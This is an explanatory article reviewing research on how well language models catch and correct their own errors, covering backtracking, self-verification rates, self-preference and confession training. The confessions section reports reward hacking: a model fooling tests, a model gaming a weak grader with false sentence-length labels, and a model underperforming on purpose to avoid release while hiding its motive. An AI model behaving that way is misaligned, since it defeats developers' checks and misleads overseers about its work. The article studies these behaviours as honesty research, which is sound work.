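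The table omits mistakes that the model openly corrected during its reasoning, because the reasoning then reached the right answer. It still shows that injected errors poorly represent a model's own. GPT-5 put its errors in the earliest calculation it plausibly could, often an easy sum such as 3 + 4. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a model's own mistakes probably occur at harder steps, where repeating the reasoning may not help.

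The two papers largely agree about a model's own errors. Yuan and colleagues could predict many wrong answers but could not get the models to correct them, and Phan and colleagues found that models seldom corrected their own errors unprompted.

### Directions that trigger backtracking

Reasoning models also visibly reconsider their answers. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to trigger backtracking mid-reasoning by using the evaluation that forms after an answer. They did not test this, but other work has looked for what triggers backtracking.

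Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. They had GPT-4o mark the backtracking in 300 of the reasoning model's solutions, then ran the same text through both models. For each model, they took the average hidden state at layer 10 shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the overall average.

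The directions worked best when taken from the state 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The two models' directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means identical). Both directions made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect on the base model.

The direction from the base model did not directly raise the score of words such as "wait", so it probably represents something more abstract. Because the base model already has this direction, the reasoning model probably didn't learn the whole mechanism from reasoning examples. This doesn't show whether the base model learned the direction from human corrections or from other text.

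The direction may not represent an error, since Ward and colleagues chose the positions used to find it by what the model did next. The direction was active almost everywhere in the text, sometimes without the model backtracking afterward, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. Adding random noise to the hidden states also made the model write "Wait" more often. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several cues that work together.

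More backtracking does not necessarily lead to better answers. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered models along a confidence direction just after they had proposed an answer. Lowering confidence made them slightly more likely to recover from a wrong answer. Raising it made recovery less likely but helped them keep right answers, or at least did no harm. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

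### How often "Wait" changes an answer

In ordinary use, models that reconsider an answer usually keep it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions by each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and counted the text between each such answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections kept the same answer or moved between two correct forms of it. For most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

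The text the models wrote after their first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would be most useful.

These figures partly reflect how good the first answers were, since a reflection should confirm an answer that is already right. The method also misses any mistake that the model corrected before reaching its first answer, and much of the useful backtracking may happen before that point.

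Training on reflections may help mainly by improving the model's first answers, rather than by teaching it to correct them. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer, with the same total amount of text. Training on the longer solutions gave 4.05 points higher accuracy on average, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. This resembles the Sudoku result, where Qwen's accuracy rose after training on corrections although the model flagged few ordinary errors.

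Spontaneous changes of approach can be associated with worse results. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) used GPT-4o to search more than a million solutions, mostly by Qwen2.5-1.5B, for such changes and found them in about 6%. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions that contained a change of approach were correct 14% of the time, compared with 33% for its other solutions.

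Hard problems explain part of that gap, which fell from 18 points to 8 after the researchers controlled for the problem and the sampling temperature. A model is more likely to change course when a solution is already going badly, so the remaining 8 points do not show that changing course does harm. In the same study, adding a cue to reconsider and asking again raised accuracy on mathematics by 8.4 points.

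Some evidence suggests that written reconsideration reflects real uncertainty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose on multiple-choice questions. In responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, a reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in other responses.

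The timing was less consistent. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often soon after the probe's top predicted answer had changed, but this did not hold on a harder set. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the written change tended to come before the change in the probe's prediction. The probe predicts what the model will answer, not whether that answer is right, so its prediction may change even when the model has made no error.

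A model can also change its leading answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. It changed its leading answer on 32% of 260 multiple-choice questions, and 52% of those changes ended on the right answer. It most often abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, such as "fish" when asked what a starfish is. Revision therefore does not require correction markers, but the changes may come from further processing of the question rather than from a judgement that the earlier answer was wrong.

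*REIN* (2026) trained a model to reflect on its drafts. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 correct ones wrong (0.9%). This was a net gain of 60 correct drafts, but most of the wrong drafts stayed wrong.

Models often give no sign of doubt when they make a mistake, which is one obstacle to correction. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models state their confidence after each step. Their stated confidence averaged between 95.1% and 99.9% at the first error, and it distinguished wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.50 is chance. When Theron inserted a statement of doubt, the models could often recover from an error. But inserting doubt about correct steps lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 percentage points, so the models were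 not checking whether the doubt was justified.

A model that notices a problem may still not fix it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 picture puzzles in which images and the placement of characters stand for words. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the solutions that explicitly noted a conflict between the answer and the clues contained no effective revision afterwards. The models corrected 3% to 23% of their wrong first answers and changed 0% to 11% of their right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.4% for Qwen 3.8 Max, the best model at correcting its wrong answers.

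Having their earlier reasoning available seems to make models less likely to abandon a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues took 60 cases in which Qwen 3.7 Plus had noted a conflict while favouring a wrong answer, and had it continue from the puzzle and a summary of the conflict, either with or without its previous reasoning. It kept the wrong answer in 57% of cases with that reasoning and 25% without it. Removing the reasoning raised the share of correct answers only from 10% to 18%, because the model mostly replaced the answers it abandoned with other wrong ones or gave none.

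## How far a model's judgement of its own work can be trusted

Someone who asks a model to check its answer usually sees only the verdict, but how far to trust that verdict depends on how often the model answers correctly and how often it endorses its right and wrong answers. On trivia questions, Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% correctly, and it endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones.

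### What an endorsement is worth

For 1,000 such answers, the rates work out as follows.

| | Endorsed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

Before Gemma checks it, an answer has a 75.5% chance of being right. If Gemma endorses the answer, that chance rises to 82% (740 out of 907). If Gemma rejects it, the chance that it is wrong rises from 24.5% to 84% (78 out of 93). A rejection should therefore change a user's mind far more than an endorsement, which should change it very little.

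The difference comes from how readily Gemma says yes. It endorses most answers whether they are right or wrong, so an endorsement is hardly news. In terms of odds:

*odds of being right after an endorsement = odds before × (share of right answers endorsed / share of wrong answers endorsed)*

Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 755 to 245, or about 3.1 to 1. The model endorses 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, so an endorsement multiplies those odds by only 1.44 (0.98/0.68). A rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 16 (0.32/0.02). Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's bias towards "yes" separately from its ability to tell right from wrong. On a scale where 0 means no bias and negative values mean a bias towards "yes", Gemma scored −1.34 for its own answers and −0.14 for unrelated answers it had not given.

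The 84% depends on how often Gemma rejects right answers, which is only 2% of the time. If the true rate were 1.5%, a rejection would be correct 87% of the time, and at 2.5% it would be correct 81% of the time.

Other models may be biased the other way. The eight open models that Samanta and colleagues tested flagged 75.7% of their wrong answers but also about a quarter of their right ones. If a model with those rates were right 75.5% of the time, the answers it approved would be right 90% of the time, while the answers it flagged would be wrong only about half the time. So a model's objections are not always more reliable than its approvals.

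The same verdict also means different things on easy and hard questions. This table keeps Gemma's rates fixed and changes only its accuracy.

| Accuracy before the check | Chance that an endorsed answer is right | Chance that a rejected answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 94% |
| 75.5% | 82% | 84% |
| 90% | 93% | 64% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 14% |

At 99% accuracy, most rejections are false alarms because there are so few errors. In practice, the rates would probably change, because a more accurate model already gets the easy questions right and its remaining errors are likely to be harder for it to catch.

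### Where reviewing an answer helps

Checking is more useful when an answer is easy to test. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions, review their answers without outside help, and answer again. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a larger Gemini Pro model.

Satisfiability was the task whose answers were easiest to check. The model receives a list of conditions such as "A or B" and "not-A or C", and has to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. If it makes A true and both B and C false, substituting those values is enough to show that the second condition fails. Finding values that work, however, can take a long search.

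The other tasks in the table come from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The figures are averages calculated from the published results, with equal weight for each model.

| Task | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 69.3% | 86.8% | 59% | 1% |
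| BBEH, open answers | 40.0% | 46.1% | 18% | 12% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 45.6% | 47.3% | 18% | 17% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 16.9% | 21.0% | 15% | 48% |

Reviewing helped by far the most on satisfiability problems. But when Stav and colleagues pooled results across models, the gains were statistically significant on every benchmark, including three word games.

The last two columns show that models can behave very differently and still gain accuracy. On satisfiability, the models corrected most of their mistakes and kept nearly all their right answers, as we would expect from good error detection. On Humanity's Last Exam, they abandoned almost half of their right answers, but their accuracy still rose because they had started with about five times as many wrong answers as right ones. Scores that low on multiple-choice questions suggest that many of the right answers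 were lucky guesses. If so, the models may have mostly replaced one guess with another when they reviewed their answers.

Whether a review helps therefore depends on the starting accuracy as well as on the two rates:

*accuracy rises if share wrong × repair rate > share right × spoiling rate*

A review that corrects 15% of wrong answers and spoils 48% of right ones raises accuracy only if more than about 77% of the first answers are wrong. At those rates, a model that started with 40% of its answers right would lose accuracy. Stronger models may have better rates. Gemini Pro started at 34% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam and gained about one point, even though it spoiled 27% of its right answers.

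To see whether ease of checking explains the gains within BBEH, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate its subtasks. The gain from reviewing correlated with how easily answers could be verified (0.65) and how much reasoning the subtask needed (0.54). On subtasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, reviewing made no difference or made results worse.

In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words, and there is no single correct clue. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It evidently responded as if it had been asked for a new clue.

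Stav and colleagues did not compare reviewing an answer with solving the problem again from scratch, so some of the gains could come from extra work on the problem rather than from checking the answer. That seems least likely for satisfiability, where the models changed few right answers.

### False statements of fact

Many facts can't be checked by substitution or recalculation. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested whether models could identify false statements they had written. GPT-3.5 Turbo first paraphrased 26,803 true sentences, then made a plausible false version of each by changing one detail, such as whether a musician came from Scotland or Ireland. In separate prompts, it judged whether each sentence contained misinformation.

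GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 21.9% of the false sentences when it had to answer at once and 58.2% when it reasoned first. The reported precision implies that false alarms also rose, from about 4% of true sentences to about 11%. Half of all the sentences were true, compared with 55% of those the model accepted when it answered at once and 68% of those it accepted after reasoning.

Reasoning probably helps because the model can write down what it knows before it judges. In the paper's example, it writes that the musician is Scottish, and the mismatch with "Ireland" is then visible in the text. The model is checking against its own answer, so this works only if it has learned the fact. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the falsehoods about geography and companies but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more readers.

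These falsehoods were injected errors, although the model wrote them. To test how natural they were, Kadotani and colleagues removed the altered detail and had the model fill the gap. It produced the same falsehood 3.2% of the time, compared with less than 0.8% by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the falsehoods resemble real mistakes, but it also means the model would rarely have made them unprompted. A model should be less likely to notice a false statement that it believes, so 58.2% is probably too high for natural errors, at least for models of that generation.

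### Current models on open-ended work

Newer models know far more, but they still overlook flaws in their own work when the task has no simple test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They had more trouble designing informative experiments and interpreting results.

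*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. One of Astra's mistakes shows how a model can have evidence of an error and still miss it. While running a small experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The missing answers were in Astra's results, but nothing there contradicted the explanation that the models were unable to answer, so Astra had to doubt its own set-up to recognise the mistake.

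Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is particularly damaging to self-correction, because a model that ranks its own draft above a better one is unlikely to revise it.

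Greater ability does not seem to reduce a model's bias towards its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and were sometimes more so. Part of the preference could be deserved, since a strong model's answers are often better, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of related models, even after the researchers accounted for true quality.

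A model can favour its own work without recognising it as its own. The same paper suggests that a model may simply rate a certain style highly and therefore write in it. If so, the same standard shapes both the draft and the judgement, so any fault in it affects both. Fleming and Daw described the same problem in human decisions.

### Giving way to criticism

Users often challenge correct answers. A model that gives in too easily will abandon some of them, and its apology is weak evidence that it made a mistake.

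Kumar and colleagues suggested a possible error to Gemini 1.5 Flash even when its answer was right. Before any special training, the model turned 30% of its right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 10% of its wrong answers. At those rates, challenging the model's answers raises accuracy only if more than about three quarters of them are wrong. A user who objects on a vague suspicion will usually be right less often than that.

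After SCoRe training, the model changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones when challenged, and corrected about 15% of its wrong ones. A challenge would therefore help even if only 14% of its answers were wrong. How readily a model yields depends heavily on what its training rewarded.

The prompt in that experiment was mild. A user who insists that a right answer is wrong puts more pressure on the model and could do more damage. Theron found that inserting doubts about correct steps caused harm, which is consistent with this.

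A user can test how much a particular model's admissions of error mean by challenging answers known to be right and answers known to be wrong in the same words, then comparing how often the model retracts each kind. If it retracts 60% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, a retraction multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by only 1.2.

### Training models to confess

A model may also detect a fault in its work but not report it in its answer. OpenAI has tried to make such faults visible by training models to write a confession, a separate report on whether the answer did what it should. According to *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a grader scores the main answer on many qualities, including correctness and style, but scores the confession only on honesty. Admitting a fault increases the reward for the confession and does not reduce the reward for the main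 answer.

ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that researchers trained GPT-5 with a confession step added 25% of the time. In the confession, the model lists the objectives a good answer should meet, judges whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts.

The grader of confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty should usually earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so fooling the tests earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but an admission that points to the trick is easy to verify. As long as the grader accepts honest admissions more than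 half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

One experiment used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader became worse at spotting failures in the main answers as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, in which it reported its own failures, but their accuracy on these failures rose to nearly 100%. Even a poor grader can confirm a failure once the confession identifies which sentence has the wrong length.

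eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives the most widely quoted result, an average "false negative" probability of about 4.4% across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is the share of all runs in which the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. It is easy to misread as the share of violations that go unreported, which must be higher. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of runs, it would have hidden or missed 22% of the violations. If it broke them in half of the runs, the figure would be about 9%. In some tests of cheating, the model reported nearly 90% of its violations.

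A confession is informative only if the model rarely admits to things it has not done. In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues had a separate model sort confessions by what they said about a particular kind of bad behaviour. When the behaviour had not occurred, the confessing model mostly denied it or did not mention it, and confession training changed this only slightly. When the behaviour had occurred, training made the model more likely to say outright that it had failed an objective instead of saying it was unsure.

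Training did not improve the confessions in every test. In one, the model learned that a score above 50% would stop its developers from releasing it, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, its confessions looked worse by the study's criteria. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

Confessions work best when the model has detected its own fault, which is their main limit as a way to find errors. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved deliberately. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* makes the same point about invented facts, which a model cannot confess to if it takes them to be true. Most of the 68% of wrong answers that Gemma endorsed are probably errors it had not detected, and a reward for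 honesty would not help with those.

Confessions could still help show whether models have special access to their own mistakes. A model writing a confession can attend to the hidden states from when it produced the answer, including any information it didn't put into words. Barak and colleagues propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. If those about its own are more accurate, the extra information helps.

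### Using a model's verdicts

Gemma's rejections seem useful for choosing which answers to check first. A person with time to check 93 of the 1,000 answers would find 78 errors by checking the ones that Gemma rejected, but only about 23 by picking answers at random. The answers that Gemma endorsed would still contain 167 errors, so when mistakes have serious consequences, those answers also need a check from outside the model.

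An outside check has to be good at rejecting wrong answers. A test that passes 98% of right answers, as Gemma does, but only 10% of wrong ones would raise the chance that a passed answer is right from 75.5% to 97%. Running code, recalculating a sum and looking up a source can all reach such rates on suitable tasks, but they can also fail, for example when a program's tests cover only part of what it should do.

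If the only option is to ask a model for another judgement, it is better to ask in a new conversation, where the models Khullar and colleagues tested rated their own code more accurately. The benefit may not extend to every measure. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking small open models to verify their answers to mathematics questions. Asking straight after the original response produced confidence estimates about as well calibrated as asking in a new prompt, and required processing 88% fewer tokens.

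A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If two judges both have Gemma's rates, the second endorsement raises the chance that an answer is right from 82% to 86% when their errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 82% when they always agree. The evidence on self-preference supports choosing a judge from another developer, since models favour the work of related models as well as their own. That doesn't guarantee different mistakes, though, as Moshkov and colleagues' graders and their outside jury overrated the same two olympiad proofs.

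A model's stated confidence in an answer needs as much caution as its verdict on whether the answer is right. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Gemma's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, and its token probabilities differed from its accuracy by 20 points.

A small set of marked answers can correct much of this. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the measured accuracy of answers with similar scores and never maps a higher score to a lower accuracy. As few as 50 marked answers were often enough. But a correction fitted to one model or set of questions did not always work on another, even though all three question sets were school-style mathematics.

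Measuring how often a model endorses its wrong answers takes more data, because only the wrong answers count. With 50 wrong answers, a measured rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A model as accurate as Gemma would have to answer about 200 questions to get 50 wrong. How often it rejects right answers is even harder to measure. If that rate is 2%, the same 200 questions would yield about three false rejections, too few to tell whether rejections are usually correct or correct only slightly more than half the time.
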